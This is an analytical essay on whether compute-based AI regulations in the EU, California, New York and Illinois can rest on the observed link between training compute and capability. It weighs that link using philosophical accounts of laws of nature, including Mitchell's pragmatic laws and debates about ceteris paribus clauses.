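# How stable must a regularity be before a regulation can rest on it? Pragmatic laws and compute-based AI rules

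## What do compute-based AI rules assume about compute and capability?

A compute threshold is the amount of computation used to train an AI model above which a law imposes duties on the developer or applies a presumption to the model. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have compute thresholds, and the United States federal government had one for a little over a year. Legislators who want to regulate the most capable models need to know which developers the law should cover before anyone can test the finished models. Developers can count compute in advance, and models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable.

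Compute-based AI rules use training compute as a regulatory proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the property the rule is meant to address. Here that property is a model's potential for large-scale harm. The connection between the two is a pattern that engineers have observed in their own products since about 2010, and it may not last. On one view, the lawlike standard, a legislature should base a rule only on a regularity that would hold under a wide range of changed circumstances. A more permissive view, the bounded standard, requires only that the regularity be reliable enough within a stated domain and period. Applying either standard requires identifying exactly which regularity the existing rules use.

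### What the laws count

Training a model means feeding it data and adjusting its parameters, the large set of numbers that make up the model, until its predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed.

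Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one NVIDIA A100, a processor used for AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a developer would need about 4,400 of them running for twelve weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP, and 44,000 to reach 10^26. Real runs fall short of the rated speed, so they need larger clusters. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing would cost roughly $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, assuming a rental price they call optimistic and excluding staff and earlier experiments.

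The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to notify the European Commission, evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once the model's cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). The consolidated version of 27 July 2026, which includes that summer's Digital Omnibus amendments, keeps this threshold.

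President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, set the American threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Companies whose models exceeded it had to tell the government about current and planned training, describe how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters), and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but some states adopted the same threshold.

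California acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Anyone who deploys one must publish a transparency report, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act originally required both more than 10^26 operations and compute costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Lawmakers then changed the definition to match California's, in an amendment that the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with an act that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois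 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three states' laws as following one template, with closely matching thresholds. The New York and Illinois acts take effect on 1 January 2027.

So New York changed its trigger but kept the number. In 2026, the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page also still listed the state's threshold of 10^26 operations, while the department gathered comments for a review due by the start of 2027.

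The laws differ in how they count compute as well as in their thresholds. Recital 111 of the EU Act, an explanatory passage, covers every activity meant to enhance a model before deployment, including pre-training (the large initial run), fine-tuning (further training, usually on narrower data) and the generation of synthetic data. California's act, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all use one identical sentence. It covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification, but does not mention synthetic data. A developer who uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to have one model write training text for another would count that compute under the EU recital, while the state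 sentence leaves open whether it counts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that the field has no agreed standard for measuring training compute.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and it added about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Downstream developers fine-tune models many times, so re-measuring each version would be a burden for little gain. The figures date from 2024, and the argument weakens if developers come to spend a larger share of their compute after pre-training.

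The compute threshold also has a different legal role in the EU than in US states. In the EU it serves as evidence. A provider can contest the presumption by pointing to what the model can actually do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. In the states the threshold is part of the legal definition, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is not a frontier model in California, whatever it can do. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the exclusion of models below the threshold among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns.

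### From operations to harm

Compute-based rules treat the number of operations used to train a model as an indicator of catastrophic risk. Heim and Koessler explain this inference as a chain of correlations in which training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk.

Loss is the amount of error in a model's predictions, and test loss is that error on data the model did not see in training. For a language model, which predicts the next fragment of text, it is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. Researchers who train a series of models to the same recipe at different sizes find that test loss falls along a smooth curve as compute rises. A fitted curve of this kind is a scaling law, and a common form is

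L(C) = L_min + (C/C0)^(-a)

where C is training compute, L_min is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer spent, C0 sets the scale, and the exponent a sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. Take some invented but convenient values: L_min = 1.5, C0 = 10^20 FLOP and a = 0.1.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible part of the loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.398 | 1.898 |
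| 10^25 | 0.316 | 1.816 |
| 10^26 | 0.251 | 1.751 |
| 10^27 | 0.200 | 1.700 |

Going from the European threshold to the American one, a tenfold increase in compute, cuts the reducible part of the loss by a fifth but the total loss by only 3.6%. The probability that the model typically gives to the right next fragment (the geometric mean) rises from 16.3% to 17.4%. Halving the reducible part would take about a thousand (2^10) times the compute. The curve also assumes that the developer scales data and parameters in proportion, so adding compute without enough good data reduces the loss less than the formula predicts.

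Whether one percentage point matters depends on how loss translates into capability, meaning the ability to complete concrete tasks, and this relationship is much less regular. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers hold that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying skill improves gradually. The article replies that people often care about all-or-nothing outcomes, since a sum is right or wrong and a car crashes or does not. The dispute changes little for a regulator, because on either account the loss curve does not show at which FLOP count a particular dangerous ability will appear. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, though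 further scaling reversed this trend in some cases.

Work after pre-training also weakens the link between compute and capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar enhancements can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the compute used. A model pre-trained with 10^25 FLOP might therefore have an official count of 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP but the abilities of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The top of that range is above the American threshold.

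Compute is even less closely tied to risk than to capability. A more capable model can do more damage in the wrong hands, and more people will rely on it, so its failures can do more harm. But the amount of harm also depends on how many people are willing and able to misuse the model, whether it helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope. Capability can also lower some risks, since a more accurate and robust model makes fewer mistakes. Heim and Koessler say that nobody has the data to tell whether greater capability raises or lowers risk overall.

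Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk" because none of the correlations is perfect. If, to take hypothetical values, the three correlations were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, with linear relations and independent errors at each step, compute and risk would correlate at 0.43, and compute would account for less than a fifth of the variation in risk.

### Which regularity the rules rest on

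The smooth curve in the table comes from one family of models that share an architecture, a kind of data and a training method. A legal threshold applies to models from every developer in every year. It therefore relies on a looser pattern, the compute-capability regularity, in which, across developers and over time, models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.

Suppose a second developer has a better recipe and gets the same results from a quarter of the compute. In the formula its C0 is four times smaller. Both firms' models obey a scaling law exactly, with the same exponent. Yet the second firm reaches at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP the loss that the first reaches at 10^25, and a European presumption that catches one model misses its equal. Scaling laws can hold perfectly while a threshold sorts models badly. (Recipes do improve, and how fast they do so decides how long a fixed threshold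 stays informative.)

Heim and Koessler object that the European counting rule's cumulative total has no empirical basis, because scaling laws describe performance as a function of pre-training compute only. The objection seems to apply more widely than they take it. No single scaling law covers two firms' pre-training runs either, if the firms use different methods, so the evidence for ranking their models by compute has to come from the historical record. The compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, while the models kept getting better. That is real evidence, but weaker than a controlled series, because later models also had better methods and data, which account for part of the apparent effect of compute.

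A compute threshold also assumes that models below it mostly lack the abilities that worry legislators. The claim that more compute brings more capability would justify examining the largest models first, but it doesn't justify drawing a line at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Scaling laws don't identify such a point. The EU and the US, worried about much the same harms, chose thresholds a factor of ten apart. With compute growing fourfold a year, that gap is about twenty months. Heim and Koessler grant that the risk at any given level of compute is highly uncertain, so a low threshold may catch harmless models and a high one may miss dangerous ones.

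### A first filter

The argument for using compute anyway rests mostly on the drawbacks of the alternatives. Direct tests of capability track risk better, but they require a trained model, and the number of users is unknown until release. Developers estimate their compute before a training run begins because they have to budget for it, so a regulator can attach duties to the run itself, such as securing the weights. Outsiders can also check the figure, because a cloud provider knows how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. Since compute costs money, a high threshold also spares universities and small firms.

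Heim and Koessler add that a developer cannot easily avoid the threshold, because with a fixed method, less compute produces a worse model. Their argument depends on the method staying fixed.

They therefore conclude that a compute threshold should work as an initial filter that triggers notification, evaluation and risk assessment. The results should mostly determine what the developer must then do about the risks. Some precautions could be required on the basis of compute alone, provided the developer can drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reaches the same conclusion and treats the threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny.

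Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued against compute thresholds in 2024. By Heim and Koessler's account, she questions whether training compute is a sound proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. They reply that her paper lacks nuance about what compute can do as a metric, what thresholds should be used for, and what existing rules require. They concede much of her criticism of the proxy, citing her for the point that the link from compute to risk is crude. They predict that any weakening of the proxy will be gradual. They mainly disagree with her about how much a law may rely on a crude proxy.

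The filter reply works better for harmless models that the threshold catches than for dangerous ones that it misses. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer files a report and runs some tests, which show that the model is harmless. If it misses a dangerous one, the tests never happen, because the filter comes first. Heim and Koessler note that rules other than those for general-purpose models partly cover dangerous models that used little compute. In Europe, the Commission's power to designate a model gives some further protection. The state definitions have no equivalent. The California Legislature recognized this gap, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

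Later writers have mostly accepted compute as a stopgap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It advises lawmakers to start from the outcome they want and to be ready to replace the metric as well as the threshold value. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier system without reference to compute, as a general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. This definition uses the property regulators care about and keeps pace with the field. But someone has to measure performance, and a developer planning a training run cannot know for certain whether the resulting system will meet the definition. Six months after that paper appeared, Illinois enacted a threshold modeled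 on California's.

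## Must a regulation rest on a law of nature?

In its strongest form, the lawlike standard would let a legislature rely only on a strict law, a generalization that is universal, exceptionless and in some sense necessary. Part of the argument for this standard comes from philosophers' attempts to explain how science works, and the rest comes from familiar ideas about what governments owe the people they coerce. Compute thresholds fail the standard, and so would nearly every other regulation.

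### Why a legislator might want a law

The threshold California enacted in 2025 applies to models that developers will train in 2027 and later, so the legislators relied on a claim about cases nobody had observed. They also relied on the counterfactual that a developer's model would have been less dangerous if it had been trained with a hundredth of the compute.

A record of past cases does not support such claims by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* gives the example of a room in which everyone is seated. "Everyone here is seated" is true, but it gives no reason to think that one more visitor would sit down. Most people are confident that an ordinary match would light if struck, but according to the encyclopedia, only because they presume that nature has laws. The philosopher Nelson Goodman held that only a lawlike statement, one that would be a law if it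 were true, gains any support from its instances. If he was right, more than a decade of larger and better models is evidence about the next one only if the pattern is lawlike.

There are also two political arguments for requiring a stable regularity. First, a government that fines companies should have better grounds than a pattern that may already have ended. Second, companies plan training runs well in advance and need rules that last, but legislators who base a rule on a passing pattern will have to change the rule when the pattern breaks.

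A regularity can support predictions without being a strict law. In reply to Goodman, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined a room of a hundred men. If a visitor asks fifty of them and all fifty say they are third sons, she could reasonably raise her expectation that the next man is one too. She might suspect that a third sons' society had booked the room, but she would not think it a law that all the men in the room are third sons. Her inference depends on her background beliefs. Similarly, a regulator who knows why more compute has helped so far can form expectations about next year's models without claiming to have found a law.

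The argument from coercion confuses lawhood with good evidence. Goodman's term "lawlike" applies to false statements as well as true ones, and a local pattern can have much better evidence behind it than a conjecture in physics. A rule can also be predictable without the regularity, since a company can work out whether a run will exceed 10^26 operations even if compute has nothing to do with capability. Only the rule's lifespan depends on the regularity. Legislators do still need counterfactual support, meaning some reason to think that the pattern would persist in cases they haven't seen.

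### The four marks of a law

Mitchell (2000), in *Dimensions of Scientific Law*, lists the features that philosophers of science have traditionally required of a law. It must have empirical content, so that it could have been false. It must also apply across all of space and time, be true without exception, and hold by natural necessity rather than by accident.

The regularity linking compute to capability has empirical content, since larger models could have turned out no better than smaller ones, and on some tasks they did worse. It would lose that content if an analyst replaced compute with "effective compute", defined as the compute that a standard recipe would need to match a model's performance. "More effective compute gives better performance" would then be true by definition and predict nothing. Similarly, Mitchell recalls that Ernst Mach regarded Newton's second law, force equals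 mass times acceleration, as a definition.

Universality is a harder requirement for the compute regularity to meet, because it covers only models that a few dozen organizations have built since about 2010, mostly by related methods. This restriction doesn't automatically disqualify it as a law, since Galileo's law of free fall covers only bodies near the Earth. But physicists can derive Galileo's law from gravitation and the Earth's mass and radius, so they know where else a similar law will hold and what the acceleration will be there. Nobody can calculate in this way where the compute pattern will stop holding.

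The regularity also has exceptions, since a developer with a better recipe can match a rival's larger training run. Because of the words "tend to", a single counterexample doesn't refute it, but those words also make it a statistical claim about a population of models, so its truth depends on which models are in the population.

Philosophers usually explain necessity with a pair of examples that Mitchell also uses. No natural sphere of gold on Earth is 100 meters across, and neither is any sphere of uranium. A uranium sphere of that size is impossible because uranium has a critical mass, above which it sustains a chain reaction, but nothing in physics prevents a gold one. The claim that no model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can give serious help to someone making a biological weapon may resemble the gold statement. If it is true today, that may be only because nobody has built such a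 model. A theory that derived a minimum amount of compute for a given ability would make the claim more like the uranium statement, but neither legal threshold comes from such a theory. Using more compute doesn't guarantee ability either, since a developer could spend 10^26 operations training on random text and get a useless model.

### A pattern that depends on choices

Beatty (1995), in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, argued that biology has no laws. On his view, some generalizations about living things are really mathematics, physics or chemistry. The rest are distinctively biological, but they lack the necessity of laws because they describe outcomes of evolution that could have been otherwise.

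The Krebs cycle, a series of eight reactions that oxygen-using organisms rely on to break down carbohydrates, falls on both sides of this line. Chemistry determines which reactions follow from the starting chemicals, the enzymes and the temperature. But oxygen-using organisms have the cycle because of evolution, since an organism makes the enzymes only if it has the genes for them, and some species skip two of the steps.

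A biological generalization is contingent in a weak sense if the conditions that made a trait common can change, so that natural selection makes the trait rare. Beatty also defends a stronger sense, in which the same starting point and the same selection pressures can lead to different outcomes, because mutations arise at random and organisms can solve one problem in several ways. Bergmann's rule, for example, holds that within a warm-blooded species, populations in colder climates tend to have larger bodies, which lose heat more slowly. The rule has many exceptions because some animals evolved thicker fur or began burrowing instead.

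Beatty wrote about organisms, and applying his thesis to AI models goes beyond anything he claims, but it fits closely. A scaling law holds once a developer has settled on a recipe, much as the reactions run once the enzymes are present. The regularity between compute and capability therefore depends on which architectures, data and methods developers use, and that is a matter of industrial history. The regularity is weakly contingent because compute became the usual route to capability while chips were getting cheaper, text was plentiful and investors were willing to pay, and any of these conditions can change. It is also strongly contingent because a developer who wants a more capable model can buy more compute, but can also collect better data, invent a better method or do more work after pre-training. The closest parallel in biology is probably Bergmann's rule, since a firm short of chips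 can use one of these other methods, much as a species can keep warm by burrowing instead of evolving a larger body.

The resemblance has limits. A developer can switch recipes between one model and the next, while a species needs many generations to change. Developers also choose recipes knowing what the law counts, whereas animals do not change in response to a zoologist's published rule about body size.

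Contingent regularities can last a long time. Beatty discusses Francis Crick's view that the genetic code began as an accident and then froze, because natural selection works against any change that would alter many proteins at once and do far more harm than good. The relation between compute and capability has a little of this rigidity, since companies have built data centers and software around present methods. But a more efficient method saves money for whoever adopts it, so commercial pressure favors changes that shift this relation.

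Knowing that a regularity is contingent doesn't settle whether it is fit for use. Beatty says he does not know whether the laws of physics and chemistry are contingent too. Mitchell (1997) replied in *Pragmatic Laws* that what matters is how, and how much, a generalization is contingent.

### Adding "other things being equal"

A defender of compute thresholds could concede the exceptions and claim only that, other things being equal, more training compute gives a more capable model. This hedge is a ceteris paribus clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) distinguishes two readings of such clauses, one in which the other factors are absent and one in which they stay constant. The compute claim needs the second reading, since nobody can train a model without data.

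Beatty's critics tried a similar repair. Under Mendel's first law, half of a sexual organism's reproductive cells carry one gene of each pair and half carry the other, but some genes don't follow this pattern. Elliott Sober and Marc Ereshefsky pointed out that a biologist can add conditions to the law that exclude these cases, so they no longer refute it. Beatty answered that with enough conditions the statement becomes a description of chemical reactions, which may well be a law but is no longer a law of biology. Similarly, adding the recipe to the compute claim's conditions turns it into a scaling law, which is more accurate but too narrow for a statute that covers every developer.

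Leaving the conditions unstated causes a different problem. *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (Earman and Roberts, 1999) discusses a dilemma posed by the philosopher Marc Lange. The law "when demand rises and supply stays constant, the price rises" is false as it stands, because a natural disaster or an outbreak of irrational behavior can prevent the rise. If an economist adds "unless something interferes", the law may mean only that the price will rise unless it doesn't.

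#### Can anyone test it?

The main objection in *Ceteris Paribus Lost* (Earman, Roberts and Smith, 2002) is that nobody can test a hedged law. To apply this to compute, suppose a laboratory trains one model with 10^25 FLOP and another with 10^26. The claim that more compute produces a more capable model, other things being equal, doesn't imply that the second model will be more capable, or even that it probably will be, because other things may be unequal and the claim includes no estimate of how often they are. Suppose the researchers also assume that other things are equal. If they can check this, for instance by confirming that both runs used the same data and method, they can write those conditions into the claim and drop the "other things being equal" clause. If they can't check it, their test rests on an untestable assumption.

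Being able to explain a regularity's exceptions doesn't make it a law. When a larger model performs worse than expected, its developer may blame poor data, and may be right. But there is also a sound chemical explanation for why each poisonous white powder is poisonous, and nobody concludes from this that white substances are safe to eat, other things being equal.

Earman and colleagues do think such statements have a use. When a cancer specialist says that smoking causes cancer, other things being equal, she is pointing to a body of precise evidence, such as the higher rate of lung cancer among smokers and laboratory results on cells exposed to compounds in smoke. On this reading, the compute claim is shorthand for particular series of models that researchers trained at different sizes, together with the historical record. This reading seems right to me for legislation, so legislators should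 look up the evidence and note which models and years it covers.

Their position does not require a government to wait for strict laws before regulating, since they credit biology, psychology and economics with achievements in prediction and explanation.

#### Do practitioners know what it covers?

Lange (2002) argues in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* that a hedged law has a definite meaning when its users share an understanding of what counts as interference. Chemists hold that a compound contains its elements in fixed proportions by mass, with exceptions for compounds like ruby, in which chromium atoms randomly replace aluminum atoms, and for chain molecules of variable length. A chemist who meets DNA for the first time can justify treating it as another exception by pointing to specific ways it resembles the accepted ones. Lange contrasts this with a man who claims that he can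 run a four-minute mile, other things being equal. The man's clause has no definite meaning, since he fails while healthy and on a good track and then blames the fact that it was the third Sunday in March.

AI engineers plausibly have the same kind of understanding as chemists. They would count a shortage of data or a faulty training run as interference, but not the fact that it was the third Sunday in March. The hedged claim is meaningful and useful to an engineer planning a run.

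A clause that sets aside interfering factors serves a regulator less well than it serves an engineer, and Lange's own account explains why. He argues that scientists need to know only the interfering factors that are frequent and large enough to matter for their purposes. Under Boyle's law, doubling the pressure on a gas halves its volume. The law's discoverers did not know that the size of the molecules and the forces between them cause small departures from it, but they could ignore these because the law was accurate enough for their uses. An engineer who compares two runs of the same training recipe can likewise ignore differences between recipes. A regulator compares models from different companies and years, so she meets these differences constantly, and some are large. She has to count a better recipe as interference, so her clause excludes many of the comparisons for which the threshold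 is used.

Lange's main example is the proposal by island ecologists that the number of species S in a group rises with an island's area A according to S = cA^z, where c and z are constants for that group of species and islands. A small island near the mainland may have more species than a large remote one, and the clause covers such cases. The law also need not hold under deliberate human intervention, because island ecologists study how species evolve and spread without it. In AI, deliberate human intervention produces every model in the sample, so a regulator has no similar ground for excluding such intervention.

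#### Replacing the clause with a regression

Kowalenko, in *Ceteris Paribus-Laws*, proposes to replace the clause with a definite list. He takes "other things" to be the factors that researchers control for in a multivariate regression, a fitted equation that separates one factor's effect from the effects of others. His examples are three studies of smoking in pregnancy. A Norwegian team measured the share of each out-breath that newborns take to reach peak flow, and found that it fell by 0.0021 for each cigarette the mother smoked per day. The team controlled for the baby's age, sex, weight and length, and for the parents' education, income and allergies. The clause therefore means "with those factors equal". A different result would not refute the finding if the two groups of babies differed in birth weight.

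A rule-maker can use a claim of this kind. American health authorities relied on such studies when they advised women to stop smoking during pregnancy, while acknowledging that the biological mechanism was not fully understood.

Suppose a researcher tries the same with AI models and fits

capability = b0 + b1 log C + b2 log N + b3 log D + error

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. In an ordinary language-model run, compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, C = kND, so log C = log k + log N + log D. The researcher can then subtract any number from b1, add it to b2 and b3, adjust b0, and get exactly the same predictions. The data can't determine the effect of compute, because holding parameters and data equal leaves compute with no room to vary. (Kowalenko notes the general problem, that closely correlated factors make a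 regression's estimates unstable.)

She would do better to leave out N and D and control for release date, developer and the kind of work done after pre-training. The hedged claim then becomes roughly "among models released at about the same time, by developers with similar methods, those trained with more compute are more capable on average". Anyone with the data can test this, and its conditions show where it stops applying. It doesn't establish whether a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2028 will be about as capable as one trained with that many in 2023.

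Kowalenko's account also treats factors outside the regression as irrelevant, given the evidence. This is reasonable for newborns, because their lungs will work the same way next year. For AI models, an omitted factor may be a training method that nobody has invented yet, and a regression on past models cannot control for it.

### What the standard would rule out

Strict laws are rare. Earman and Roberts find them in fundamental physics, such as Einstein's equation for gravitation, and argued in 1999 that other sciences were unlikely to have any. In 2002, writing with Smith, they conceded that Sober had shown their argument to be vulnerable, but they still believed something close to its conclusion. Kowalenko is more hopeful and cites candidates from biology, including an equation relating an organism's metabolic rate to its mass and temperature.

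Even on the hopeful view, few regulations could meet this requirement. A building code that requires gaps for metal to expand in heat relies on a formula that Earman and colleagues decline to call a law, because it is exact only when nothing presses on the metal from outside. A tax meant to reduce smoking relies on the law of demand. A requirement to put vitamin C in infant formula relies on the link between vitamin C and scurvy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among generalizations with exceptions. Drug dosing rules would fail too. A limit on how much enriched uranium a plant may keep in one container comes closest, since physics fixes the critical mass. But the critical mass varies with the material's shape and surroundings, so even this rule needs stated conditions or a wide margin.

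A standard that accepts the uranium limit as a law but rejects the human need for vitamin C is too strict to guide legislation. The generalizations it excludes still support predictions and counterfactuals, which is what legislators need from a law of nature. A defender could adopt the looser version, which requires only that a regularity hold under a wide range of changed circumstances. The need for vitamin C easily meets that requirement, because people have it in every country and every decade. The compute pattern meets it less clearly, because it depends on training methods that companies are paying researchers to replace.

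## What is a pragmatic law, and how can stability come in degrees?

The human need for vitamin C and the link between compute and capability both fall short of a strict law, but a sensible legislator would not trust them equally. Mitchell developed her account of laws to describe such differences. She was concerned with biology, whose generalizations many philosophers had refused to count as laws. She proposed comparing generalizations by the conditions they depend on and how long those conditions are likely to last.

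### Three ways to ask whether something is a law

In her 1997 paper, Mitchell distinguished three ways of deciding whether a science has laws. In the normative approach, one starts with a definition, such as the four marks of a strict law, and checks each generalization against it. In the paradigmatic approach, one starts with agreed examples of laws, usually from physics, and looks for a resemblance. In the pragmatic approach, which she prefers, one asks what scientists use laws for, namely prediction, explanation and successful intervention, and how well a given generalization supports these uses. A pragmatic law is a generalization that supports them to some degree, even if it is local and has exceptions.

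She objects that the normative approach recognizes only laws and non-laws. Philosophers modeled natural necessity on logical necessity, which a statement either has or lacks, so every generalization that misses the standard is simply a non-law. This puts Mendel's law of segregation in the same category as "all the coins in Goodman's pocket are copper", even though breeders can plan crosses with Mendel's law and the generalization about coins has little use.

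Martin Carrier took the paradigmatic approach when he defended biological laws against Beatty. He pointed out that laws in physics also have boundary conditions, and that some, such as those for superconductivity, hold only in restricted domains. Mitchell finds such comparisons useful but incomplete. They don't explain why the examples from physics count as laws, and they treat very different examples as alike.

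In her own reply to Beatty, she accepts that Mendel's law depends on a particular evolutionary history and could have been otherwise. But the rate at which bodies fall near the Earth depends on the Earth's mass, which is also a product of history. Contingency therefore can't be what separates biology from physics.

Sober had tried to rescue biological laws by writing the history into them:

I → (if P then Q)

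Here "if P then Q" is the biological rule and I stands for all the historical conditions that made it true. Mitchell objects that this formula fits physics and biology equally well, so it doesn't show how they differ. Fourier's law of heat flow also has an I, because it presupposes that the universe has not reached a uniform temperature. That condition arguably dates from the first three minutes of the universe and is extremely unlikely to change, so stating it adds little. In Mendel's case, I covers a complex mix of selection pressures, available mutations and the absence of disturbances. Any of these may change, and a small change may lead to a very different outcome.

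### From mass-energy to the coins in a pocket

Mitchell therefore replaces the line between laws and accidents with a continuum. The table lists most of her examples in her order, with what would have to be different for each one to fail.

| Generalization | What would make it fail |
|---|---|
| Mass-energy is conserved | A change in extremely stable features of the universe |
| Mass is conserved | Energies high enough to turn matter into energy |
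| The entropy of a closed system does not fall (second law of thermodynamics) | A wildly improbable arrangement of molecules |
| No sphere of uranium-235 is more than 100 meters across | A change in how uranium's particles interact |
| Bodies near the Earth fall with a fixed acceleration (Galileo's law) | A different mass for the Earth |
| No natural sphere of gold is more than 100 meters across | A different history of how gold formed and gathered |
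| Half of an organism's reproductive cells carry each gene of a pair (Mendel's law) | A change in the genetic or environmental conditions that favor an even split |
| All the coins in Goodman's pocket are copper | Somebody adding a quarter |

Conservation of mass shows why Mitchell does not reserve the word "law" for the top row. Lavoisier published it in 1789, and until the twentieth century scientists would have thought it had no exceptions. They now know that it fails in nuclear reactions, but they still use it every day. She concludes that a law can have exceptions and remain useful as long as its users have some understanding of where it applies.

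On this view, the gold example loses much of its contrast with uranium. Stars produced the Earth's gold long after the Big Bang, and how much of it gathered in one place depended on how the solar system formed. A different history might have left a larger lump, and one may exist elsewhere in the universe. Still, the supposed accident about gold depends on facts that are very durable by human standards, so it is much closer in stability to Galileo's law than to the coins.

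We can also misjudge where a generalization falls on the continuum. Physicists long regarded spontaneous emission, in which an excited atom gives off light unprompted, as an inherent property of matter. Serge Haroche and Daniel Kleppner reported in 1989 that placing the atom between mirrors or in a cavity can nearly eliminate the emission. The regularity had always depended on the atom's surroundings, but nobody had noticed because the surroundings had always allowed emission.

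The second law of thermodynamics is hard to place in the table because it could fail without any change in background conditions. The molecules of a gas could gather in one corner by chance, with the underlying laws of physics intact. Mitchell ranks it below the conservation of mass-energy partly because its predictions are overwhelmingly probable rather than certain. Mendel's laws fall short in a different way, and a single scale cannot represent both kinds of shortfall.

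### What a user has to know

Mitchell therefore describes generalizations by several parameters, two of which, stability and strength, concern the world itself. Stability is how far the conditions behind a generalization persist across space and time. Strength is how tightly one variable fixes another, from low probability to determinism. A generalization can have one without the other. "This loaded die always lands on six" is strong but holds only until someone swaps the die, whereas "a fair die shows six about once in six throws" is a weak guide to any one throw but has held for as long as people have made fair dice.

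Her other parameters concern how people represent a regularity:

- **Abstraction** is how much detail the generalization leaves out. Someone studying tides can ignore the fact that some water molecules contain deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. A chemist using nuclear magnetic resonance to detect the hydrogen in a sample cannot, and often chooses a solvent with deuterium in it so that the solvent's own hydrogen does not interfere.
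- **Simplicity** can justify using a theory known to be false, as when navigators rely on rules of thumb from Ptolemy's astronomy.
- **Cognitive manageability** is whether people can actually work with the generalization. Before fast computers, scientists had to keep to linear equations that they could solve.

The 1997 version of the list also includes accuracy, judged by the purpose at hand. A crude link between a chemical and insect deaths may be enough for eradicating a pest, while getting bees to breed faster may require detailed knowledge of the mechanism.

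These parameters determine how much a user has to know before she relies on a generalization. If a law held everywhere and always, she could apply it without considering where the evidence for it came from. Mitchell argues that almost no scientific law permits this. A user has to know under which conditions the generalization held before and whether those conditions hold now. The less stable the conditions, the more of this information she needs.

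Even the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, does not include the conditions for using it. The gas must have many molecules, and the energy of their interactions must be tiny compared with their energy of motion. Someone using the law in a laboratory has to work out what these conditions mean for a particular gas at a particular temperature and pressure.

Generalizations further down the table require more checking before someone can use them. Someone who drops a stone need not check that the Earth still has its usual mass. A breeder who expects a pair of genes to split evenly should know whether the pair is an exception, such as one with the T-allele in house mice. Someone who wants to know whether a new coin in Goodman's pocket is copper has to look at the coin, and then the generalization adds nothing.

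The coin case suggests that a generalization stops being worth using once checking its conditions takes as much work as checking the outcome directly, though Mitchell doesn't state this limit.

### Where the compute pattern falls

Mitchell wrote long before any legislature adopted a compute threshold, so using her parameters to describe the compute-capability regularity extends her account to a case she does not discuss.

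#### Stability

The link between compute and ability has low stability, and it is less stable across years than across developers. In any one year, the leading developers use similar chips, data and methods, so the conditions behind the link vary little between companies. Over several years, methods improve and a given ability takes less compute to reach. A comparison of models released in the same year would therefore be a more stable basis for a rule than a fixed number such as 10^26 operations.

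The compute pattern falls somewhere between Mendel's law and the coin claim on the continuum of stability. It is less stable than Mendel's law, whose conditions have lasted far longer than human beings have existed, because it depends partly on training methods that companies are trying to improve. It is more stable than the coin claim because it survives single exceptions and has a known explanation: more compute lets a developer fit a larger network to more data.

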